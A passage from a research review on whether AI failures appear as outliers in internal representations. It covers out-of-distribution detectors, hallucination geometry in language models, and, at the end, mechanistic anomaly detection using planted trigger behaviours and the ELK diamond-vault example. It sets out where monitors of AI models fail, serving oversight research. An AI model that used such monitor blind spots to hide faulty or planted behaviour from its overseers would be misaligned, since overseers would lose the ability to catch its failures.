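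The oracle's error is an estimate of how much information the features lack. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might lower it. A linear classifier can only find differences that lie along a straight line. If unfamiliar states sat at the center of the thin Gaussian shell described earlier, a linear oracle would score about 0.5, even though distance from the center would perfectly separate familiar and unfamiliar states.

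In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured the same kind of gap on images, text and scanned documents. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a supervised linear reader recognized CIFAR-10 pictures from the final features with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance reached 0.635. This pair is unusually hard because CIFAR-100's fine categories cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows. In a second set of tests, which gave the supervised reader a different summary of the network's behavior, the gap was only 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most similar pairs. Distance therefore often does nearly as well as supervision, but the overseer can't tell in advance when it will fall short.

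An earlier version of Balachandran's paper reported that the gap grows steadily as the unfamiliar data become more similar to normal data, with a correlation of −0.79. The current version retracts this claim because the similarity measure was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

The paper also gives an example of states that are typical but easy to separate. A benchmark of scanned documents labeled memos as the anomaly, even though memos were among the training categories and in the reference set. One distance-based detector scored 0.326, well below chance, while the supervised reader scored a perfect 1.000. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

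The effect also occurs without retraining. In 20 controlled comparisons on image classifiers, Balachandran kept the network fixed and changed only whether the supposedly abnormal class was in the reference set. The best distance score ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class included and from 0.81 to 1.00 with it excluded. Supervised readers scored at least 0.96 either way, so the network represented the class equally well in both cases and only the definition of normal had changed. An overseer whose record of normal operation includes unnoticed failures would have the same problem detecting those failures.

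### Directions that don't transfer

In experiments by Li and colleagues, directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened the detection of textures and iNaturalist. So even if the difference lies in a few directions, an overseer who learns them from one collection of unfamiliar pictures may not be able to reuse them on others.

For example, suppose normal features follow a standard bell curve in two dimensions, centered on (0, 0). Textures shift the center to (1, 3) and animals shift it to (1, −3). The best direction for detecting textures points toward (1, 3) and gives an AUROC of 0.99. Animals shift 2.5 standard deviations the opposite way along that direction, so their AUROC is 0.04. The horizontal direction detects both, but with an AUROC of just 0.76 for each.

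Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this problem inflates reported results. They fitted a linear direction to a classifier's features in two ways. First, they fitted it on half of an unfamiliar collection and tested it on the other half, which is the usual check. Then they fitted it on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. For comparison, they used a simple distance-based score that was not fitted to any unfamiliar data. The entries are average AUROCs.

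| Score | 11 ImageNet networks | 6 CIFAR-100 architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted to unfamiliar data | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Direction tested on the collection it was fitted to | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Direction tested on a new collection | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The fitted direction looks almost perfect on the usual check. On a new collection, most of the gain disappears for ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 the direction does worse than the score that used no unfamiliar data. Lee and Kang conclude that these fits mostly learn to recognize a particular dataset. The effect was several times as large when the fitted score could use information about which known category a picture resembled, so it may partly be learning what a collection contains, such as many things that look like fences.

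Given this result, a high oracle score shows only that the features separate normal pictures from one given collection, not that they contain a general signal of unfamiliarity that a better detector could find. More varied fitting data helps somewhat, since Lee and Kang found that the loss on new collections shrank with every collection they added and was still shrinking when they ran out of collections.

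### Confidence has a different blind spot

Many detectors ignore distances and use the classifier's confidence. The last layer gives each category a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $\ell_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The simplest detector flags a picture when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Others use the highest logit, the entropy of the probabilities, or an "energy" score that combines all the logits.

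A classifier's softmax probabilities only compare the known categories with each other, and there is no output for "neither." If a classifier trained only on cars and trucks gives a dog image a truck logit 5 higher than its car logit, it assigns "truck" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. Li and colleagues trained a small network on these two categories, and its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on trucks.

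The problem persists in larger models. Across 14 image models and the same three unfamiliar collections, the highest-probability score averaged an FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the other three scores also averaged over 60%. The strongest model accepted 45% to 56% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, depending on the score, compared with 83% to 86% for ResNet-18.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in language. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on data like its training data. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the four scores had an FPR@95 of 95% to 96%. An uninformative score would accept 95% of both groups, so this is no better than guessing. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the FPR@95 is 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

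The caption result is a less serious failure than the network's labeling a dog as a truck. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may well have judged many of them correctly. In those cases, high confidence would be appropriate and an alarm would be unhelpful. For the dog, the network had no correct answer available.

### Ambiguous pictures raise false alarms

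Confidence can also be low because an ordinary image fits several categories. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories. A classifier should divide its probability among them, perhaps giving none more than 40%. A detector that flags low confidence would then rank the desk as more anomalous than the dog image that was classified as a truck with 99.3% confidence.

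Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several correct labels. The models were much less certain about these pictures than about the rest. Confidence scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6. Raising the threshold to catch more unfamiliar objects would therefore also reject many normal scenes with more than one object.

Krumpl and colleagues found a related weakness in their 56 classifiers. They split the normal pictures into those the classifier labeled correctly and those it got wrong. They then measured how well each detector's scores separated each group from unfamiliar pictures, and how well the same scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows three of their 21 detectors. The last, GRAM, checks correlations between activations at many layers.

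| Detector | Unfamiliar vs. correctly labeled | Unfamiliar vs. mislabeled | Correctly labeled vs. mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The confidence score is fairly good at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar pictures, which is why it doesn't separate those pictures well from unfamiliar ones. GRAM does separate them, because it rates familiar pictures as equally normal whether the classifier gets them right or wrong. An overseer could therefore use GRAM to detect unfamiliar pictures, but not to catch errors on familiar ones.

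### Attempts to fix the classifier

Distance and confidence fail on different pictures, but combining them has not reliably improved detection. Li and colleagues put the two scores on the same scale and added them. This helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A more elaborate published combination didn't consistently outperform its component scores either. When two objects produce the same features in a network, everything the network computes from those features is also the same, including its confidence.

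Another remedy, called outlier exposure, adds unfamiliar pictures to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known categories for those pictures. Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most collections of new objects, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of known objects, which a good classifier should still recognize, because the training had also made the network unsure about pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly.

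Adding an "other" category means a classifier doesn't have to assign every picture to a known category, but someone has to choose the examples of "other". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The transfer problem therefore remains, since the category works for anomalies that resemble its examples, and an overseer worried about unforeseen failures can't supply such examples.

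The case against ensembles is weaker. Training several networks and checking where they disagree should reveal epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data don't determine the answer for an input. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects remain just as unfamiliar. With unlimited data, the networks would agree completely, and no input would count as out of distribution by this measure.

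To demonstrate this, they kept a ResNet-18's features fixed and fitted only a final layer, with an approximate probability distribution over its weights, to sort airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary classifier. But a final layer has few weights, and normal data can determine them all. A full network can fit the same data in many ways that disagree on other inputs, and more normal data may not remove that disagreement. The experiment did not train separate networks, so it shows that the uncertainty can vanish, but not that it does in a real ensemble. Even a perfect ensemble would still measure doubt about which known label applies, so if every member learns that furry things are cats, they will all agree that the dog is a cat.

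### What large-scale pretraining adds

A network trained on more varied data should learn to keep more distinctions. A model that has learned to represent hundreds of dog breeds, for example, won't give them all a cat's features. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many kinds of images generally helps, and they tested how much it helps using 12 models. The largest was a version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on 142 million unlabeled pictures. Its oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, meaning that the oracle misranked more than one in 20 pairs of one normal and one unfamiliar picture. This error fell very slowly with scale, and the best detector always did worse than the oracle.

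Newer models have done better. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without changing its weights. It fitted a single Gaussian to the model's features for normal pictures, using no category labels. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for three model sizes.

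| Normal vs. unfamiliar pictures | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet categories vs. similar unfamiliar ones (average of two collections) | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |

On the difficult comparisons, detection improves steadily as the classifier gets larger, and the choice of detector matters less. Barkley and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a typicality score based on a small diffusion model. In the hardest test, the difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small classifier to 0.005 with the large one. When two such different scores agree, unfamiliar pictures probably do have unusual features. This is the best evidence so far that better representations can make the outlier assumption more accurate.

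The DINOv3 result doesn't contradict the main argument of Li and colleagues, which concerns classifiers trained only on the normal categories. DINOv3 wasn't trained on those categories alone, so its training didn't favor discarding what lies outside them. Such results also call for caution because the "unfamiliar" test inputs may resemble the pretraining data. In a separate comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that some detected ImageNet-OOD far better than others with nearly the same accuracy. Those models had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, from which the "unfamiliar" pictures came. The data for a model pretrained on a large part of the web may likewise have included many of the objects used to test it, but would not have included a truly new failure.

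A model pretrained on general data can also fail to learn the distinctions that a narrow task needs. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using pretrained networks on single-domain collections such as medical and satellite images. The entries are FPR@95, so lower is better.

| Network | Pictures from outside the domain | New categories within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, left unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |
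| Pretrained, then trained further on the domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |

The unchanged network almost never mistakes a photograph of something else for a medical image, but it misses most new categories of medical image. Further training on medical images makes it somewhat better at detecting new categories but much worse at rejecting unrelated photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore use the unchanged network first, to reject anything that isn't a medical image, and then use the specialized one to examine what remains. Detecting new medical categories is the harder task, and the specialized network's features still miss most of them.

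Barkley and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, averaging the internal states over all the tokens of a text. Mahalanobis distance detected user requests outside a fixed list of supported topics with an AUROC of 0.856 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.903 in the one with 4 billion. For telling film reviews from other kinds of text, the AUROC changed little, from 0.939 to 0.951, and the much older and smaller BERT scored 0.965. Unfamiliar topics can therefore be easier to detect in larger language models, but they aren't always. Both tests measure only whether the text is unfamiliar, not whether the model handles it correctly.

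## Where do a language model's confident errors lie among its internal states?

A language model can answer an ordinary question with a plausible false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. Some hallucinations change from one attempt to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times. An overseer can catch such errors by asking again, but that doesn't work for confident errors, where the model gives the wrong answer a high probability or repeats it every time.

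Few studies have directly tested whether the internal states behind confident errors lie far from those behind correct answers, as expected if failures are outliers. Most of the evidence comes from small models, from prompts that may not have produced errors, or from methods that need labeled errors to find a difference. Researchers use Mahalanobis distance as a hallucination score, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a measure of how familiar a text is, not how confident the model is in its answer.

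### Three proposed kinds of error

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) offers an explicit theory of where errors should lie. Korun studied the static embeddings of 11 models, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before it does any processing. These vectors form clusters of related words, and Korun proposes three types of hallucination that differ in how they relate to the clusters. The last column of the table gives prompts that Korun later used to provoke each type.

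| Proposed type | Supposed cause | Predicted position | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to the center | The context is too weak to favor any subject | Short vectors with low similarity to the clusters | "It is" |
| Commitment to a wrong cluster | The context points to the wrong meaning | High similarity to a cluster | "The bank announced record levels of" |
| Gap in coverage | The prompt combines ideas that never met in training | Low similarity to every cluster | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

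Korun considers commitment to a wrong cluster the most dangerous type of error because the model's confidence will be high. Korun also predicts that these errors fit a familiar cluster unusually well, so a detector that flags poor fit would rate them as especially normal. Drift to the center could also escape a distance score, for the same reason that the center of a Gaussian does. Under Korun's theory, then, only coverage gaps should reliably look like outliers.

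### The tests on GPT-2

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) tried to provoke all three types in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Korun wrote 15 prompts per type, had the model continue each one for 60 tokens, and recorded the last layer's internal state before each new token. Another 25 prompts on ordinary subjects supplied about 1,500 reference states, grouped into 40 clusters. Korun ran the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

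The table shows the averages. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Measure | Drift prompts | Wrong-cluster prompts | Coverage-gap prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the five nearest clusters | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Similarity to the nearest cluster | 0.9936 | 0.9933 | 0.9930 |
| Length of the internal state | 245.8 | 243.6 | 237.3 |

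Only the coverage-gap prompts differed consistently from the others. Their states were the shortest in 19 of the 20 runs, but only by about 3%. The difference was statistically significant in just four runs against the drift prompts and three against the wrong-cluster prompts. Korun's typical effect size means that a coverage-gap prompt had shorter states than a prompt of another type about 64% of the time. No measure separated the drift prompts from the wrong-cluster prompts in more than three runs.

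Coverage gaps stood out more clearly in the static embeddings of the words that GPT-2 produced. These embeddings were longest for coverage-gap prompts in every run, and significantly longer than for wrong-cluster prompts in 18 of them. But a word's static embedding is the same in every context, so this mostly shows that prompts full of rare technical terms lead to rare words. Korun acknowledges that rare words in the prompts could also explain the difference in internal states.

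Korun also used thresholds from the reference states to sort every new state into a type. The coverage-gap zone was set to contain the quarter of reference states least similar to any cluster. Only 14.8% of the states from coverage-gap prompts fell in that zone, and another 9.2% fell in the drift zone, which overlaps with it. The two zones together held 24% of these states, but by construction they cover at least 25% of the reference states. An alarm based on these thresholds would have flagged the supposed failures no more often than ordinary text.

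The experiment also shows how easily such studies can mislead. The 60 tokens that follow one prompt resemble each other, so 900 tokens from 15 prompts provide far fewer than 900 independent observations. When Korun treated the tokens as independent, similarity to the nearest cluster differed significantly between coverage-gap and wrong-cluster prompts in 80% of runs. The figure fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance, when Korun first averaged over each prompt.

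Korun concludes that GPT-2 does not represent failure as a large departure from its normal states, since even the coverage-gap states were more than 99% similar to the reference states. That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of GPT-2's states point in nearly the same direction. For example, the hypothetical states (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although they are opposites in the only coordinate that varies. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), changes the similarity to −1.

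### Whitening, and a signal that vanished

Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, dealt with this problem by whitening the states, which means removing their mean and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The new coordinate along direction $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot v_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}}.$$

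Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference states, $v_i$ is one of the directions in which they vary independently, $\lambda_i$ is their variance along $v_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Korun kept the 256 directions with the most variance, which together account for 99.7% of the total, and doubled the number of prompts to 30 per type.

If we ignore $\epsilon$, the length of a whitened state is its Mahalanobis distance within the directions kept. Korun's comparison of whitened lengths therefore tests the standard anomaly score. The types differed significantly on this score in only 5% to 10% of runs, hardly more than expected by chance.

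Similarity to the nearest cluster worked somewhat better after whitening. It averaged 0.180 for wrong-cluster prompts, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps, which is the predicted order. The difference between the highest and lowest groups was significant in 12 of 20 runs, and in eight after correction for multiple comparisons. Wrong-cluster and drift prompts differed significantly in only three runs after correction. Korun expects a larger model to separate them better but has not tested one.

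Korun also measured the entropy of a state's similarities to the 40 clusters, which is high when the state resembles many clusters about equally. With the original 15 prompts per type, the types differed significantly on this measure in 90% of runs. When Korun added 15 more varied prompts per type, that figure fell to 5%. The earlier result was an accident of which prompts Korun had chosen, and it recurred because all 20 runs used the same ones.

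Korun also examined the 256 directions in which GPT-2's states vary least, which account for less than 0.1% of the variance. Wrong-cluster and coverage-gap prompts differed along these directions in 90% of runs. Korun describes this effect as genuine, but it may also be false, because Korun found it with the same 15 prompts per type that had produced the false result and did not repeat this analysis with 30.

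Neither paper checks whether the outputs were wrong, and this is the most serious limit of both. Korun defined the groups by the kind of prompt. GPT-2 continued "The bank announced record levels of" with "deposits thus far". This continuation is sensible and uses the right sense of "bank", yet its states count as examples of commitment to a wrong cluster. The statistical tests also compare the three types with each other instead of with text known to be correct, so even a clean separation between types would not have shown that any of them lies far from normal.

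### Wrong answers that share the right frame

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) explains why some errors should be hard to find by their position in a vector space. Marín studies sentence encoders, networks separate from the language model that turn a text into a single vector. Their training places texts close together when they share vocabulary and subject, whether or not they are true. A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" or "Canberra". Both are Australian cities and fit the question, so Marín predicts that an encoder will place the two answers close together.

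These vectors come from outside the language model that gave the answer, so the results don't show where errors lie among that model's own states. The model may represent the difference between the two cities' roles even if an encoder doesn't. But the argument could also apply to internal states, to the extent that they reflect subject and phrasing more than truth.

Marín tested the prediction on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each come with a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. An AUROC above 0.5 means a method tends to rank the true answer above the false one.

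| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Similarity between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Directional score, tested on held-out questions | 0.535 |
| Separate model that judges whether the answer follows from the question | 0.311 |
| Classifier trained on labeled answers | 0.731 |

The directional score subtracts the question's vector from the answer's and checks whether the difference points in the same direction as it does for known correct answers. On new questions it did little better than guessing. Scoring answers by their similarity to the question did worse than guessing, because the false answers lay closer to the questions than the true ones. An overseer who took closeness to the question as a sign of a good answer would prefer the misconceptions.

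The trained classifier did find a difference. Marín attributes it to writing style, because TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones. This is plausible, but Marín did not repeat the test with answers matched for length and tone. If the explanation is correct, a high score on TruthfulQA is poor evidence that a classifier detects falsehood.

Style can also make detectors look better in other tests. Marín had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, and matched these wrong answers in length to correct ones. Marín then measured how often an encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one (guessing would give 50%). Across four encoders, the rate was 69% to 78% on these answers and 88% to 97% on HaluEval, a widely used collection of false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request.

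The rate also depended on the kind of error. It was 87.8% for answers that described how something in the world works, but only 56.9% for answers that followed a fixed technical pattern, such as explanations of programming commands. One answer of the first kind described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in words from a different part of biology. The rate was lower for the second kind because a wrong technical explanation can keep the same structure and vocabulary as the right one. All the wrong answers came from one person, so other people's mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

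### Errors that the model repeats

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) studies "stubborn hallucinations", false answers that a model gives confidently and consistently. By definition, these answers also barely change when the input changes slightly. True knowledge has the same properties, so neither confidence nor agreement between repeated answers should distinguish the two.

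They hypothesize that facts and confident errors differ in the curvature of the model's loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a given answer and depends on the model's parameters. A fact that appeared in many contexts during training should have a low loss over a wide range of parameter values. If the model memorized an error from sparse or noisy data, the loss should be low only in a narrow range, so that a small change in the parameters raises it steeply.

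Measuring this curvature directly is expensive, so Liew and colleagues approximate it. They take the model's own answer as if it were correct, pick out the main name in it, and compute the gradient $g$, which shows how the loss on that name would change with the parameters of the last layer block. They then add random noise to the question's embeddings and compute a second gradient $g'$. The score is

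$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr),$$

which is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction a lot.

To test the score on confident answers, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the model was highly consistent. Some of these consistent answers were right and some were wrong. The table compares the AUROC of the gradient score with those of semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, and two published scores based on the spread of a model's hidden states.

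| Model and question set | Semantic entropy | Hidden states, effective rank | Hidden states, EigenScore | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.782 |
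| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The gradient score was best on all six sets, though on two of them it led by only about 0.01. The hidden-state scores were weak but better than guessing, so Liew and colleagues' claim that such methods fundamentally fail on stubborn errors is too strong. Neither hidden-state score measures distance from a reference set, so the table doesn't show how Mahalanobis distance would have done.

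The explanation is less certain than the result. A separate check supports the hypothesis, since the loss curved 2.5 times as sharply on average around stubborn errors as around facts. But the proof that links the score to curvature assumes that the gradient at the undisturbed question is zero. The score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so under this assumption it would be zero for every answer. In practice the gradient is usually larger when the model is less sure of its answer, so the score may partly measure small differences in confidence. Confidence could differ across the test questions, because even if all five answers had to agree, an answer with a probability of only 80% would pass about a third of the time.

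This method needs no labels or reference set, and across all the questions, whether or not the model answered confidently, it beat the other scores for three models and four question sets. It therefore transfers better than most detectors of wrong answers. It works because it assumes that errors are fragile, and it has to disturb the model to test for that fragility. Liew and colleagues warn that it may also flag rare facts, which a model has to memorize from few examples in much the same way.

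### One prompt, two answers

When a model answers the same question correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, we can directly compare its internal states on the right and wrong runs. Akarlar (2026) did this in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, sampling 20 answers to each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong answers. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, three times and with a wrong answer, such as Yangon, 17 times.

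Before the model picks its first token, all 20 runs have the same internal state. A monitor that reads only the end of the prompt, like the one by Min and colleagues, must therefore give them all the same score. At best, that score could indicate that the prompt is risky. Better statistics or more labels would not help the monitor distinguish the wrong runs from the right ones.

Once the first tokens differ, the states differ too, because the model is now processing different text. On 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analyzed this way, the model's predictions diverged clearly at the next step. This doesn't make the wrong runs outliers, since Yangon is a large, well-known city and continuing a sentence about it is ordinary for a model.

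Akarlar argues that the model goes wrong early and is then hard to correct. To test this, Akarlar copied the internal state at one layer from a wrong run into a right one, and the reverse. At the most effective layer for each direction, copying a state from a wrong run made 87.5% of right runs go wrong, while copying one from a right run corrected only 33.3% of wrong runs. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16%. Replacing the state at several steps in a row corrected more of the wrong runs.

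The asymmetry is less certain than it looks. Each figure is based on 24 trials, and Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers without correcting for multiple comparisons. The control experiments also cover only repairs. When the model answered these prompts again without any copying, it was right 10.4% of the time, so right runs may be easy to spoil simply because the model usually gets these prompts wrong. Copying states from an unrelated prompt into right runs would have tested this.

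Akarlar trained a probe to predict how often the model would go wrong on a prompt, using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Across 61 prompts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual error rates, but the probe had mostly learned to recognize the kind of prompt, such as questions about real capitals or sentences about invented treaties. Among prompts about invented things alone, the correlation was −0.05, and among prompts with a false premise it was −0.20.

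Akarlar also sorted the same states into five clusters without using the error rates. The largest cluster held 23 of the 61 prompts, most of them about invented people, places and theories, and had the highest error rate, averaging 83%. The two smallest clusters held simple factual questions and arithmetic, and had error rates of 7% and 9%. An overseer who used this collection as a reference set and treated small groups as abnormal would flag the most reliable answers. The proportions reflect Akarlar's choice of prompts, but the example shows why a state's membership in a distinct cluster doesn't tell an overseer whether to worry about it.

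### Evidence that errors do stand apart

Other studies report that wrong answers have distinctive internal states. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, make one of the strongest claims. They divide a model's chain of reasoning into steps and average the internal states within each one. In their projection of these averages, 83.9% of first errors fall more than one standard deviation outside the spread of correct steps. Only 41.1% of later steps in the same chains fall outside the normal region.

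A threshold of one standard deviation is easy to exceed. In a bell curve, 32% of points lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and in a two-dimensional version 61% do. More importantly, Alvarez and Baheri used correctness labels to construct the projection. They first subtracted the mean of the correct steps in each chain, then chose the 16 directions that best separated first errors from correct steps.

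The first of these operations makes wrong steps look farther from the mean than correct ones even when their states come from the same distribution. Suppose a chain has four correct steps and one wrong one, with all five states drawn independently from one distribution. Because the mean is computed from the correct steps, their average squared distance from it is 0.75 times the total variance, while the wrong step's is 1.25 times. In 16 independent dimensions with equal variance, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.84. Real reasoning steps are not independent draws, but the example shows that the 83.9% can't be read as a measure of how far wrong steps lie from normal.

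Alvarez and Baheri present this version as a diagnostic upper bound, not a usable monitor. They train a second detector to imitate it from raw internal states, without needing labels when used. The table gives AUROCs for judging individual steps.

| Test | Version that sees the labels | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model as in training | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Different language model | 0.90–0.92 | 0.33–0.59 |
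| Data set left out of training | 0.59–0.91 | 0.51–0.63 |

The usable detector works very well on the model it was trained on but not on others. This is understandable, since there is no reason to expect two networks to represent the same thing along the same direction, and an overseer could train a new detector for each model. The detector also fails on new data sets, which is a more serious problem. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.965 when training included similar examples and 0.514 when it didn't. If Marín is right about the style of that collection, the detector may have learned to recognize hedged sentences.

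Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no detector based only on geometry is guaranteed to find an error whose states look like those of correct reasoning.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Some of the evidence for displacement comes from models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. In *ROT*, Du, Zhan and Yang (2026) examined 3,000 descriptions by one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared each token's state with the average state of the earlier text and with that of the image, both weighted by the model's attention. On average, the states of tokens that named nonexistent objects were less similar to both the text and the image than the states of other tokens were.

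This looks like real displacement, and computing the score requires no labels. But the score measures how far a state lies from its own context, not from a record of normal operation, so a token's state could lie far from its context and still resemble many normal states. A difference between averages is also a poor guide to how many individual errors a threshold would catch, and Du and colleagues describe their score as an indicator of risk, not a calibrated classifier. Their correction based on the score reduced hallucinations in several models, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to LLaVA.

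In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result: in two image-describing models, the states for truthful and hallucinated captions formed distinct clusters in a two-dimensional plot. They paired each hallucinated caption with a truthful one for the same image, so the result shows that labeled groups differ, but not that an overseer with only truthful captions would have flagged the hallucinated ones. The models had written the hallucinated captions, while people had verified the truthful ones, so wording may account for part of the difference. But filtering out the directions associated with hallucination reduced invented objects on several tests, so some of the difference probably reflects the error itself.

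### What geometric scores respond to

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) varied one property of an answer at a time. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, together with answers that were correct, wrong, irrelevant, self-contradictory or incomplete. They computed three scores that need no training. Two of these are the hidden score, which measures the volume that the answer's internal states span, and the attention score, which measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

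Within a single subject, the scores could detect wrong numbers. For the largest errors, the best AUROC was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. When Yeats and colleagues mixed the three subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.57 for the hidden score and 0.60 for the attention score, because the scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. These two scores detected irrelevant answers across all subjects with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. A monitor based on them would mostly detect off-topic answers, but confident errors are usually on topic.

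Yeats and colleagues found a way to remove the effect of the subject. They changed the number in the answer by small amounts, such as 1, 2 or 5, scored each altered version, and measured how far the original score lay from the others. This raised the AUROC for two of the scores to 0.96 on the smallest errors in mixed subjects. In this comparison, the correct answer stands out because its score is lower than those of the altered versions. The method needs plausible alternatives, which are easy to produce for a number but harder for an explanation.

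None of these results concern confident errors, however. Yeats and colleagues wrote the answers themselves and gave them to the model as input. If a model can correctly calculate that 46 × 53 is 2,438, a wrong product in its input may well produce an unusual internal state. But when a model is confidently wrong, it assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, and the correct answer might be the one that produces the unusual state.

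*D-Score* (2026) also leaves out errors that the model represents as true, because it defines hallucinations as unsupported claims that the model itself represents as unlikely to be true. It proposes a score that rises when the model's internal states for a text spread over more directions, and that needs neither training nor repeated sampling. The reasoning is that the model must represent a false claim together with signs of its own doubt.

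Trained probes may also add less to error detection than their results in isolation suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from everything observable in a model's output, then added the model's hidden states. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. On their tasks, most of the information about errors in the hidden states was already available from the output.

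## Can unusual internal processing be detected when researchers plant it?

Confident errors are hard to study because researchers don't know in advance which answers will be wrong, or what process inside the model will produce them. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the abnormal behavior, for example by training a model to answer wrongly when a certain name appears in the prompt. They then know which cases a detector should flag. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for outputs a model produces by an unusual process.

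### Good outputs for the wrong reason

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022. Suppose a model predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a robber is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model may correctly predict that the cameras will still show a diamond. Nobody could tell from the predicted pictures that a theft is coming.

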